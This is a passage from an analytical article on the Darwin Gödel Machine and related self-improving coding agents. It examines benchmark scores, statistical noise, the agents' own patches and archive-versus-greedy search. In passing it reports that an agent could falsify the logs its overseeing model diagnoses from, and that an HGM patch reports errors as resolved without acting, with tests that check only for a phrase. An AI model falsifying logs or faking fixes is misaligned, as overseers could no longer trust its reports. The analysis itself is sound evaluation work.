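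A stricter design would keep the two uses apart from the start, as Rong He does in a separate experiment with small models. The editing model reads failures from one set of questions, a second set is used to choose which edits to keep, and a third, used in neither step, gives the final score. This would have added more testing to a DGM run that was already expensive.

### What the agents cannot change

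The following parts of the DGM stay the same throughout a run:

- the formula for drawing parents
- the rule that admits every viable child to the archive and never removes one
- the rules for picking topics, including the three preset goals
- o1 and the prompt for diagnosis
- the benchmark tasks, the hidden tests and the program that grades patches
- the rules that decide which agents get more tests
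- the weights of all the models
- the sandbox, the time limits and the number of iterations

An agent can change anything in its repository, not only its tools and prompts. Agents in the best SWE-bench lineage also rewrote `llm_withtools.py`, which sends messages to the model and handles its replies. The line that names the model is in `coding_agent.py`, so an agent could in principle edit that too.

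Agents can also affect the fixed parts indirectly. An agent's own code writes the log that o1 reads, so changing the logging changes the evidence for the next diagnosis. An agent that recorded less about its failures would get a worse diagnosis, and one that recorded false information could cause a wrong diagnosis without changing the outer loop's rules.

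## How much did the agents improve on SWE-bench and Polyglot?

After 80 iterations, the best agent in the SWE-bench run solved 50.0% of its test tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the exercises that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

### Which tasks the SWE-bench score covers

The DGM tested each agent on at most 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every new agent got ten tasks, all from Django. Agents that could still edit code got 50 more, half from Django and half from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. An agent got the last 140 tasks only if it solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. Of those 140 tasks, 118 come from Django and 22 from Astropy, an astronomy library.

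The whole set therefore covers three repositories, and Django accounts for 153 of the 200 tasks. The set of 50 follows an existing small version of the benchmark, which its designer meant to be representative. The team seems to have chosen the last 140 less carefully. These run in alphabetical order through Astropy and stop partway through Django, which suggests that the team took tasks from the top of the full list until it had enough.

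The 200-task subset was probably no easier than the full benchmark, since OpenHands, a coding agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of those 200 tasks and 53.0% of all 500. But we can't infer from this how the DGM's best agent would do on the other repositories, which played no part in the search.

If an agent solves 100 of 200 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 3.5 percentage points. Luck could easily account for a few points of a 30-point rise, but not for the whole rise.

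### Why the Polyglot gain shrank on the full benchmark

The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 19 of the 50 exercises in the search subset (38.0%) but only 69 of the full 225 (30.7%). The first agent scored about the same on both, solving 7 of the 50 (14.0%) and 32 of the 225 (14.2%).

The first agent was the starting point, whereas the best agent was selected for its score on those 50 exercises. An agent selected this way tends to be lucky as well as good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Part of that luck is getting exercises that happen to suit it, and the luck doesn't carry over to new exercises.

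If an agent's true success rate is 30.7%, its score on 50 exercises has a standard error of about 6.5 points. By a rough calculation, the highest score among five equally good agents would average 7 to 8 points above that rate, which is close to the actual drop of 7.3 points.

Luck could therefore explain the whole drop, but the scaffold may also have overfit to those exercises, since the search had used them for 80 iterations and o1 had read the hidden test results for some of them. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

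Even the full-benchmark score includes the exercises used in the search. If the best agent solved the same 19 of those again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. On the same assumption, the first agent solved 14.3%, so the score still doubles on exercises that had no influence on the search. In *Hyperagents*, a later project with the same first author, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this overlap by searching with 60 exercises and running the final test on the remaining 165.

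For SWE-bench, there is no second score from the full benchmark. The winner's curse should be weaker for this result, because luck affects a score on 200 tasks less than a score on 50, and few agents took the 200-task test. But agents were chosen for that test partly by their scores on 60 of the same tasks, so the best agent's true rate may well be a few points below 50%.

### Would another run do as well?

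Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 50 exercises, scores are multiples of 2%, and the only three that fit this mean and standard deviation are 38%, 42% and 42%. If those were the scores, the run behind the headline score was the lowest of the three.

This is good evidence that the Polyglot result was not due to chance. However, each of the three scores comes from the best agent found in a search, so their mean of 40.7% is inflated in the same way as the 38.0%.

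The paper reports only one DGM run on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks. A second run would probably also have improved a great deal on the first agent, but one run isn't enough to tell whether it would have ended at 42% or 55%. That uncertainty matters more when comparing the DGM with other versions of itself, such as one without an archive, because the gaps between versions are smaller than the improvement over the first agent.

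### How the agents compare with human designs

The DGM's best agent solved 100 of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, effectively tying with OpenHands using CodeAct v2.1, which solved 102. In April 2025, OpenHands was the best of the open-source leaderboard entries that the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), so the difference between them comes mainly from the scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source systems still did better.

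Aider, a coding assistant whose developers tested it on their own benchmark, Polyglot, while improving it, is a less demanding comparison. The DGM's first agent scored below Aider and its best agent scored far above it, although the team shows Aider's score only as a line on a chart, without a number. That chart uses the search subset, on which the DGM's score is inflated, but Sakana AI cites the full-benchmark score of 30.7% when it tells general readers that the DGM far surpasses Aider.

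The comparison also gave Aider only one attempt at each exercise, whereas its developers had been measuring their progress with two.

### Do the gains carry over to other models and tasks?

If a scaffold is better in general, it should also help a model that played no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues tried this by changing the model, and also by testing each run's best agent on the other benchmark:

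| Best agent from | Tested on | Model during the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
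| Polyglot run | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent transfers well. It gained even more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model it evolved with. In the first agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% and the older model 20.0%, but in the improved agent Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 9.5 points ahead. The first agent was apparently too limited to show the difference between the two models.

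The Polyglot agent's gains hardly transferred to the Claude models. With either one, it solved about three more of the 225 exercises than the first agent, which is well within the noise. This gain of just over one point, compared with 16.5 points with o3-mini, suggests that the improvements don't generalise across models, although the team interprets the results as a sign that they do. Most of the changes found in this run seem to have helped o3-mini in particular. Switching the first agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no self-modification, raised the score slightly more than the whole run did.

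Tests on the benchmark an agent had not evolved on gave consistent results. On Polyglot, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench came within two points of the best agent from the Polyglot run.

The team also ran the DGM on only the Python exercises in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the ordinary run, but worse on the other languages. It still clearly beat the first agent and Aider on languages the search had not included.

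### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

These scores are now out of date. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 97.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 88.8% at about one cent per task.

Both models worked in mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench website describes as a simple loop with no special scaffold structure. Its only tool is a Bash shell, whereas the DGM's first agent also had a file editor. Mini-SWE-agent now reaches a score almost twice the DGM's best, and nearly all of that difference comes from the models.

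Few evaluators still trust the benchmark to rank the strongest models. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because the scores have saturated, and OpenAI had already dropped it in February over faulty tests and memorised answers. The 97.0% score adds to OpenAI's case. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks and judged them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that fails only 15 tasks must have passed at least 67 of those 82.

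A model can pass such a task if it has memorised the answer. In Django task 14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning recalled the parameter from Django's release history. That task and the three other Django and Astropy tasks that OpenAI used as examples of memorisation are also among the DGM's 200 tasks.

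Like memorisation, the faulty tests undermine the DGM's own comparison less than they undermine rankings of the best models, because the first agent, the best agent and OpenHands were all scored on the same tests. Many tasks with valid tests also remained unsolved as the score rose from 20% to 50%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made the same switch in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-Bench Pro is also saturating quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on its public set, which has 731 tasks in four languages, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

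OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported a record Polyglot score of 88% in August 2025. That score still led the official ranking in June 2026, as copied in Steel.dev's *Aider*, but mainly because the ranking lacked newer models. Even an open-weight model in the ranking, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 74.2%, compared with the DGM's 30.7%. The ranking's scores allow a second attempt, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, but it is still very large.

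### What a 30-point gain over a weak agent means

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. The DGM's first agent scored 31 points below OpenHands running the same model. The DGM impressively closed nearly all of that gap without a person writing the code, but it ended at a level that human designers had already reached. If the search had started from OpenHands, the same skill at self-modification might have added only a few points.

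Newer models have less to gain from a better scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI tested some models in more than one scaffold. The elaborate scaffolds did no better, and the results give no sign that a better one would add 30 points. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. Some of the gap may come from the commercial agents doing less work, since they finished in about a quarter of the time and cost half as much or less per task.

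Scaffolds still matter, though their effect can vary widely between models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 69.8% and 92.3% across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in all of them. Model scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rose significantly after an upgrade in February 2026, but that upgrade changed the test environments and token limits along with the scaffold.

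The DGM can still produce large gains from a weak start. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran it on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. Their own method, which never tests new agents on benchmark tasks during the search, reached 85.6% from the same first agent. If a model can find improvements this large just by reading the agent's code, many of them were probably fairly obvious. Starting from a scaffold that people had already tuned would be a harder test of self-improvement, even if the gain were much smaller.

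## What did the agents change in their own code?

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the first agent by six patches, and the best Polyglot agent differs from its starting point by four. Zhang and colleagues published all ten. Most of them either make the file editor more precise or have the agent attempt a task several times and keep the best result.

### The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent

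| Step | Change | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bash tool and whole-file editor | | 20.0% |
| 1 | Reject patches that are empty or touch only tests, then retry | Checking | |
| 2 | View a chosen range of lines | Tool | |
| 3 | Replace one exact string instead of a whole file (agent 24) | Tool | 40.5% |
| 4 | Summarise old messages when the input gets too long | Context handling | |
| 5 | Make three attempts, test each, and let a model pick one | Workflow, checking | |
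| 6 | Show earlier attempts to later ones, and use the model only for ties | Workflow | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues give scores for only some of these agents. They also report that two agents in this lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

The crude check in step 1 treats a file as a test if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder and supplied all of the first 60 tasks. Astropy keeps its tests deep inside the package, so the check would accept an Astropy patch that touched only tests. It would also accept a patch containing only a stray script for reproducing the bug.

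Step 2 added less than it seems to, because the first agent could already view part of a file with its Bash tool. The tool's description included instructions for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file with the command `sed`. The patch let the agent view part of a file in the editor too.

Step 3 produced agent 24, from which many later agents descend. It removed the command that overwrites a file and added `str_replace`, which replaces one piece of text with another. If the old text is missing from the file or appears more than once, the tool changes nothing and returns an error. In the Django username task, the same faulty pattern appears in two classes, so replacing the pattern alone would fail. The model would have to include a neighbouring line, such as the class name, and make two separate replacements. This takes a little more work, but the model can't change the wrong place without noticing.

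**Step 4** deals with the context limit. The original code checked for the error that signals an overlong input but did nothing about it. The new code asks the model to summarise everything except the last two messages and then continues from the summary. Long inputs also caused Claude to write out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using its tools.

**Step 5** made the agent attempt every task three times, each from a clean copy of the repository. It then runs the project's existing tests on each valid patch and has a model compare the candidates. The existing tests can show that a patch broke something, but they usually can't show that it fixed the bug, because the tests for the fix are hidden. Several candidates will often pass equally well, so the model has to choose between them.

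From the second attempt on, this patch's prompt asked for "a different approach", but each attempt began with an empty message history, so the model had no record of the earlier ones. Step 6 fixed this by putting the earlier patches and their test reports into the prompt. It also selected the candidate with the best test score and used the model only to break ties.

The function that runs these attempts also handles self-modification, so if the DGM had picked the final agent as a parent, that agent would have written up to three versions of its next edit and chosen one.

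### One feature built in two ways

Zhang and colleagues compare two agents whose patches were both meant to let the editor change part of a file. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%.

Agent 6 kept the old `edit` command and gave it three modes: replace the whole file, edit by line number, or replace a "token", meaning any piece of text. Several details of this design could cause trouble:

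- The whole-file mode remained the default, so the model could easily go on rewriting entire files.
- The token mode replaced every occurrence of the text. In the username task this would fix both patterns in one step, but a model that gave only `$` as the token would change every dollar sign in the file.
- A safety check cancelled a line or token edit if the first three or last three lines of the file changed too much. Adding a new function at the end of a file would usually fail for this reason.

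Agent 24's tool has one way to edit an existing file and refuses ambiguous requests. This is probably a better design, but the scores don't measure how much better. Agent 24's patch started from an editor that could already show a range of lines, whereas agent 6's patch started from the original editor. Agent 24 had also inherited the check for empty patches. The two agents were apparently tested on different sets of tasks, since 23.3% is 14 of 60 and 40.5% is 81 of 200. The 17-point gap is too large to be luck alone, but some of it may come from the edits agent 24 inherited.

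The published requests for these two agents seem to have been swapped. The request printed for agent 6 is for string replacement, which agent 24 has, and the one printed for agent 24 is for editing by line or token. If the labels are wrong, each parent built roughly what o1 had requested, and the important difference between the agents came from o1's proposals, not from the parents' coding.

### The lineage of the best Polyglot agent

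The Polyglot run arrived at similar changes in a different order. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the agents in between.

1. The first patch (workflow and checking) lets the agent make up to three attempts. After each one it runs the test command for the exercise's language, and it puts the results into the next prompt. It stops early if everything passes. The official tests are hidden, so the agent depends on whatever other tests are in the folder, including any the model has written.
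2. The second (tool) adds line-range viewing, string replacement, insertion at a given line and an undo command to the editor. It keeps the command that overwrites whole files.
3. The third (tool) changes the insertion command so that new text goes after the given line instead of before it. Since the smallest line number allowed is 1, the command can no longer add text at the top of a file that already has content.
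4. The fourth (checking) extracts more detail from the test output, such as the names of failed tests, and adds stock advice to the next prompt, for example to deal with runtime errors first.

The code in the first patch is rough. It counts passed tests by how often "PASS" or "ok" occurs in the output, so a line that reads "not ok" counts as both a pass and a failure. A comment in the code describes this as "a simple example" and suggests better parsing. The fourth patch adds better parsing for Python, JavaScript and Rust, but C++, Go and Java still rely on the old count. Also, if no attempt passes all its tests, the agent submits the last one, even if an earlier attempt passed more of them.

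None of the ten patches adds a third tool, perhaps because o1 was instructed to prefer modifying an existing tool over suggesting a new one when either would work. The agents also gained no memory that lasts from one task to the next, although the survey by Ren and colleagues counts memory as one of the four parts of a scaffold.

### Were any of the changes new?

As techniques, probably none of them were. Human designers had published close equivalents of the most important ones before the DGM appeared.

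SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, showed the model one window of a file at a time and let it replace a range of lines. Aider had long asked models for search-and-replace edits. Agentless, also from 2024, generated many candidate patches, filtered them with the project's existing tests and chose among the rest by majority vote. Aider's benchmark procedure already gave models the test errors and a second try.

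The closest match to the agents' editing tools is one that Anthropic released in October 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model that wrote the DGM's patches. Its commands were `view`, `create`, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. The Polyglot agent's second patch added the last three under the same names, and the names of settings such as `view_range` and `insert_line` also match. Claude had very likely learned this design in training. Much of the wording in the first agent's tool descriptions also matches Anthropic's, so the first agent looks like a version of Anthropic's agent with the finer editing commands removed, several of which the search later restored.

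The first agent's code also contained strong hints about what to add. Its editor description ended with "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." The diagnosis prompt gives o1 the agent's code, so o1 could propose the missing features. Steps 2 and 3 of the SWE-bench lineage added both.

Like step 1, steps 4 and 5 resemble the designers' preset goals. Step 4 fits "solve context length", and step 5 fits "solve stochasticity" because making several attempts makes the result depend less on chance. The published patches don't record which topic led to which edit, so we can't tell whether these goals prompted the changes.

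Some of the code for step 5 was also there from the start. Unchanged lines in the first patch show that `coding_agent.py` already imported a function for scoring test reports and another called `score_tie_breaker`. Wang and colleagues, who reused the DGM's first agent, mention two more functions, one that summarises a project's existing tests and one that runs them and writes a report. The first agent's main routine used none of these. Step 5 connected them into a working procedure, which is useful engineering but much easier than inventing the procedure. The Polyglot agent likewise started with a list of test commands for each language.

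The DGM showed that models can identify these improvements, write them as working code and combine them over several generations without a person editing the agent. But the model had already learned these designs in training, and the scaffold had obvious gaps, so the results are weak evidence that the same process would find improvements unknown to human designers.

### Repairs or extra attempts?

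The best SWE-bench agent uses its model far more than the first agent, which has one session with the model per task. After step 5, the agent has one session to find the relevant tests, three to attempt the task, up to three to test the results, one to compare the candidates and one more to test the winner. It only logs the result of that last test, so the final session can't change the answer. Zhang and colleagues confirm that their better agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

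Most of the gain came before step 5, so extra attempts probably don't explain most of it. The score had already reached 40.5% at step 3, when the agent still stopped at the first patch that passed its simple check. The first three steps added roughly 20.5 of the 30 points. The last three added the other 9.5, or 19 of the 200 tasks, and the summaries from step 4 may account for some of those. Both scores are noisy, so the true split could be somewhat different.

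Most of the gain therefore seems to come from repairing a deliberately limited scaffold. Results from Anthropic's own agent, which had only a Bash tool and the string-replacement editor, support this interpretation. Anthropic reported that it solved 49.0% of the full SWE-bench Verified with the same Claude model, almost the score of the DGM's final agent on a somewhat different set of tasks. Agent 24 had similar tools but scored 8.5 points lower, so other details, such as prompts and length limits, must matter too.

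Rong He offers another way to estimate how many failures came from the scaffold. In the SWE-bench run, about 17% of an agent's failures involved either an empty patch or a loop in which the agent kept exceeding the context limit. Steps 1 and 4 address these problems. The 17% figure is a lower bound on scaffold failures, because a clumsy editing tool can also lead to a wrong patch without causing either problem.

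The effect of the new editor could be separated from that of repeated attempts and selection by testing the first agent twice, once with three attempts, the selection procedure and its original editor, and once with the new editor and only one attempt. The Polyglot lineage can't separate the two effects, because its first patch introduced repeated attempts and no scores were published for the later steps.

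A bare scaffold seems to limit newer, stronger models less. Wang and colleagues started one run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) from an agent with only Bash and no file editor. Using GPT-5 mini, this initial agent solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified, and the best agent found by the search solved 61.4%. The gain was 8.2 points, compared with 30 for the DGM, even though the HGM run started from a barer scaffold. The models, time limits and search methods all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

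### What agents in later systems changed

Wang and colleagues picked out one HGM agent for its "iterative refinement", in which it tests and revises its work several times within one modification. They see the agent as motivated to modify itself repeatedly without being told to. In the published code, however, the loop that retries and revises was already there before the patch. The patch adds a function for resolving errors automatically, but it only produces messages about what it "would attempt", such as installing a missing module. The function skips the real action, according to comments in the code, but still reports the error as resolved.

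The tests that came with this feature also check little of substance. One is supposed to check that a missing colon in a Python function gets repaired, but it only looks for the words "Fixed syntax" in the repaired file. A function that pasted those words into the file without adding the colon would pass. The DGM's weaker patches at least did some of what they were meant to do. The HGM example shows that a child agent can be added to a search tree even if its new code does nothing useful, as long as the rest of the agent still works.

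Many HGM agents also saved their changes as files inside their own repository. The next patch then added a file that itself contained a patch, which produced nested plus and minus signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this record could help an agent see how one modification affects later ones. In the example they print, the file is `attempt_history.md`, a log that the agent's code wrote automatically and that the next patch apparently included by accident. Another change in the same listing deletes the code that wrote the log.

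In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a system that bases some edits on several task records at once. They describe its changes as reusable improvements to the workflow. On Polyglot, the score with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The improved scaffold also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scoring 96.9%. How much the scaffold contributed to that second score depends on what DeepSeek would achieve with the starting agent.

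Live-SWE-agent, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues published in 2025, writes its own tools while working on a task. It starts each task with the simple Bash-only scaffold of mini-SWE-agent, and its prompts encourage the model to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, the model writes the tool as a script and uses it straight away. The tool might be an editor with clearer error messages or a program for reading an unusual file format. Live-SWE-agent does not search over agents, maintain an archive, or use benchmark tests to decide which tools to keep.

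Live-SWE-agent's design suits tools that only one project needs, and the DGM's diagnosis prompt discourages such tools. But the model has to spend time writing tools again for each new task, whereas the DGM's agents inherit a finished editor. Live-SWE-agent also doesn't change its main loop, so it can't discover a procedure like step 5, in which the scaffold starts several attempts and compares them. Still, if a current model can write a suitable editor during a task, that is much faster than getting one through a two-week search.

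## Does an archive beat always building on the best or the latest agent?

The DGM keeps weak agents because they may lead to strong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by running the system with simpler rules for choosing parents. On SWE-bench, the DGM reached 50.0%. A greedy version that always modified its best agent reached 39.7%, and one that always modified its latest viable agent reached 23.0%. Only the greedy version is a real test of the archive, and the team seems to have run it only once on each benchmark.

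### Where the stepping-stone argument comes from

Most search methods score each candidate by how close it seems to the goal and build on the high scorers. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that this can keep a search from ever reaching the goal, because the score may not reward the steps that lead there. They give the example of a woven finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. You must first push them together, which seems to trap them further. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score leads the search away from the goal.

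They tested the argument with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the most successful ones. In the ordinary version, success meant finishing close to the goal. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, while the real route led through places that scored much worse.

In the alternative, novelty search, distance to the goal played no part in breeding. A network succeeded if its robot finished somewhere new, which they measured by

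$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ final positions nearest to it, taken from the other current robots and a stored list of earlier robots whose final positions were new at the time.

Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 runs, goal-directed search in 3, and random parent selection in 4, so choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random. On an easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took 18,274 trials on average and goal-directed search took 56,334.

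Novelty search has its own weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering out of the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search solved it in 2.

The goal-directed search kept a population of 250 networks rather than strictly hill-climbing, yet it failed in 37 of 40 runs. Having many candidates didn't help much in this maze, because the misleading score still decided which of them reproduced. This matters for the DGM, whose archive also keeps many candidates.

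### Go-Explore's archive

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that plays video games and uses an archive in a way that is closer to the DGM's. (Jeff Clune is a senior author of both papers.) Earlier programs that looked for unfamiliar situations could explore half of one area, drift into another, and lose the way back to where they had left off. Go-Explore stores each distinct situation it reaches, along with the moves that lead there. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, returns to it, and explores from there. Every stored situation always has some chance of being picked.

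The game Pitfall shows why this can help. Rewards are rare and many actions lose a few points, so standard learning programs stood still or paced near the start. No earlier program had scored above zero under the same conditions. Go-Explore averaged almost 60,000 points with some simple knowledge of the game built in. On another game, Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged about 43,800 points without such knowledge, nearly four times the previous best.

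### How much of this applies to the DGM

Zhang and colleagues took inspiration from Go-Explore for the DGM's parent selection. Both systems can return to any stored item and favour items they have used less. But Go-Explore also checks whether a situation is new. Its simplest version shrinks each game image to 11 by 8 pixels and treats situations as the same if their shrunken images match.

The DGM has no such check. The paper calls the factor $1/(1+n_i)$ in its selection formula a "novelty bonus", but the factor depends only on how many viable children an agent has. An agent whose patch only reworded a comment would enter the archive and get the full bonus. Because the DGM chooses parents mainly by score, it is more like the goal-directed search that failed in the maze than like novelty search, although it never throws an agent away.

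The DGM also makes far fewer attempts than novelty search did. When novelty search solved the hard maze, it needed about 35,000 trials on average. A DGM run produces 80 children, and about half of them don't work. With so few attempts, each modification of a weak agent leaves one fewer for the strong agents.

Improving a coding agent may also be a less deceptive problem than getting a robot through a maze, because a programmer can often make the same two edits in either order, while a robot can't skip a corridor. The DGM's two main runs found similar features in different orders, and o1 sometimes proposed the same feature several times. A greedy search that drops an agent with a good idea may therefore come across the idea again and try it on a better agent.

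But some edits depend on each other. One patch made the best SWE-bench agent attempt each task three times, and the next let it see its earlier attempts when making later ones. The first patch might have been of little use without the second. If it had lowered the score, a greedy search would have abandoned that branch before reaching the second. We can't tell from the argument alone how common such pairs are.

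### The run that always edits the latest agent

| Rule for picking the next parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any viable agent, weighted by score and number of children (the DGM) | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far (greedy) | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest viable agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the run that always builds on the latest agent "DGM w/o open-ended exploration" and treat it as their main test of the archive. That run ended only 3 points above the first agent on SWE-bench and level with it on Polyglot.

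But this run lacks selection by score as well as an archive, since each viable child replaces its parent whatever its score. If a patch ruins half of an agent's abilities but leaves it able to edit code, the damaged agent becomes the only possible parent, and every later agent descends from it. This is closer to a random walk than to hill-climbing. The agents were also worse at producing working children. Only 32.5% of new agents in the SWE-bench run were viable, compared with 51.3% in the DGM's run.

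A search can avoid this without an archive by rejecting any child that scores lower than its parent. So the 27-point gap on SWE-bench shows only that a search needs some form of selection. Selection can raise scores even when the edits are random, a possibility Rong He later studied with a simulation.

The DGM run on SWE-bench also cost more, about $22,000 compared with $10,000 for the "latest" run. This probably didn't affect the result much. The gap is partly because better agents take longer tests and cost more to run. With a larger budget, the "latest" run could have made more edits, but it still would have had no way of favouring the good ones.

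### How convincing is the greedy run?

The greedy run is the relevant comparison because it keeps selection and removes only the chance to go back to other agents. The DGM differs from it in degree, since the DGM's formula already strongly favours high scorers.

On SWE-bench, greedy search finished 10.3 points behind the DGM. It scored about the same as agent 24 in the DGM's winning lineage (40.5%), which came before the patches that added repeated attempts. Greedy search may have found most of the basic repairs and missed the later workflow changes, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

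Luck in testing would seldom produce a gap this large if the greedy agent took 200 tasks, but it could do so fairly often if the agent took only 60. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points with 200 tasks and about 7 with 60. The figure of 39.7% doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of either total, so a few results may be missing, or the figure may be an average.

On Polyglot, the gap is 8 points, or only 4 exercises out of 50, which on its own could easily be luck. But greedy search's 30.0% is well below all three of the DGM's Polyglot runs, which averaged 40.7%. If greedy runs vary as little as DGM runs, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.06. Greedy runs may well vary more, because a greedy search commits to whatever it finds early.

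The greedy rule probably did worse, but how much worse is very uncertain. Measuring the difference properly would require several greedy runs on each benchmark, with the best agents tested again on new tasks.

If greedy search is worse, the reason may be the winner's curse rather than deception. Suppose an agent that can really solve 40% of tasks gets a lucky 47% on a 60-task test. Greedy search will then build only on that agent, and a later child that can really solve 45% will beat the recorded 47% only about one time in three. Greedy search would usually pass over this improvement, while the DGM would keep the child and might build on it later.

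This is a good reason to keep agents that seem slightly worse, but it has nothing to do with stepping stones. Testing the leading agent again would also help, because its score would tend to fall back to 40%. Retesting may also take less compute than maintaining many branches.

Another standard remedy for getting stuck is to run a greedy search several times from the start and keep the best result. Zhang and colleagues give no cost for their greedy run. If it cost about as much as the "latest" run, they could have done two greedy runs for the cost of one DGM run. The better of the two might still have scored lower than the DGM, but the comparison would have been fairer.

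### The two dips in the winning lineage

Zhang and colleagues present the two drops in score along the best SWE-bench agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, as evidence for open-ended exploration. A greedy search would not have modified the lower-scoring agents, so it would never have produced this particular descendant.

The dips would support the stepping-stone argument if the two agents really were worse than their parents. The paper shows the size of the dips only on a chart, and a small dip is weak evidence that an agent is worse, because a child exactly as good as its parent will score lower nearly half the time by chance.

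Early in the run, agents solved a little over 20% of their tasks. If a parent and child are equally good at that level and each take 60 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7 to 8 points, and the child will trail by 5 points or more about one time in four. The true chance is somewhat lower because parent and child take the same tasks. By iteration 56, agents were scoring much higher and the best had taken 200 tasks, so a 5-point drop would be a little more informative if both agents had taken the longer test.

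Testing the two agents and their parents on all 500 tasks would show fairly reliably whether the dips were real. This would cost about $12,000 at the paper's estimate of $350 per 60 tasks. But even if a dip was real, the search may not have needed it. The patch that lowered the score might have been a mistake that later patches repaired, in which case the same improvements would have worked at least as well on top of the better parent.

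*Hyperagents* also reports that many of the paths to the best agents in its archives pass through lower-scoring ones. But here too, in a large tree with noisy scores, we should expect some drops in score on the way to the best agent even if no agent is a true stepping stone.

### SICA, a system built on greedy search

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), published a month before the DGM appeared, describes SICA, a system built on the greedy rule. The best agent so far reviews the results of all earlier agents, proposes an improvement and implements it in its own code. SICA then tests the new agent on several benchmarks.

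"Best" here means the highest utility, which takes account of time and money as well as correct answers. For each problem, SICA computes

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p_{\text{score}}$ runs from 0 to 1, the cost is in dollars and the time is in seconds. If the agent hits the 300-second limit, SICA halves the result. This gives speed a lot of weight. An agent that spends 2 dollars and fails after 130 seconds gets 0.34. One that spends the same amount and solves the problem, but runs into the time limit, gets 0.35.

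SICA's first agent is more elaborate than the DGM's. It can delegate work to sub-agents, and a separate model checks about every 30 seconds whether any of them is stuck. But its file editing is just as crude, because it can only overwrite whole files. It runs mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which the DGM also used on SWE-bench, and uses o3-mini for some of the reasoning.

Over 15 iterations, which cost about 7,000 dollars, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Progress was uneven:

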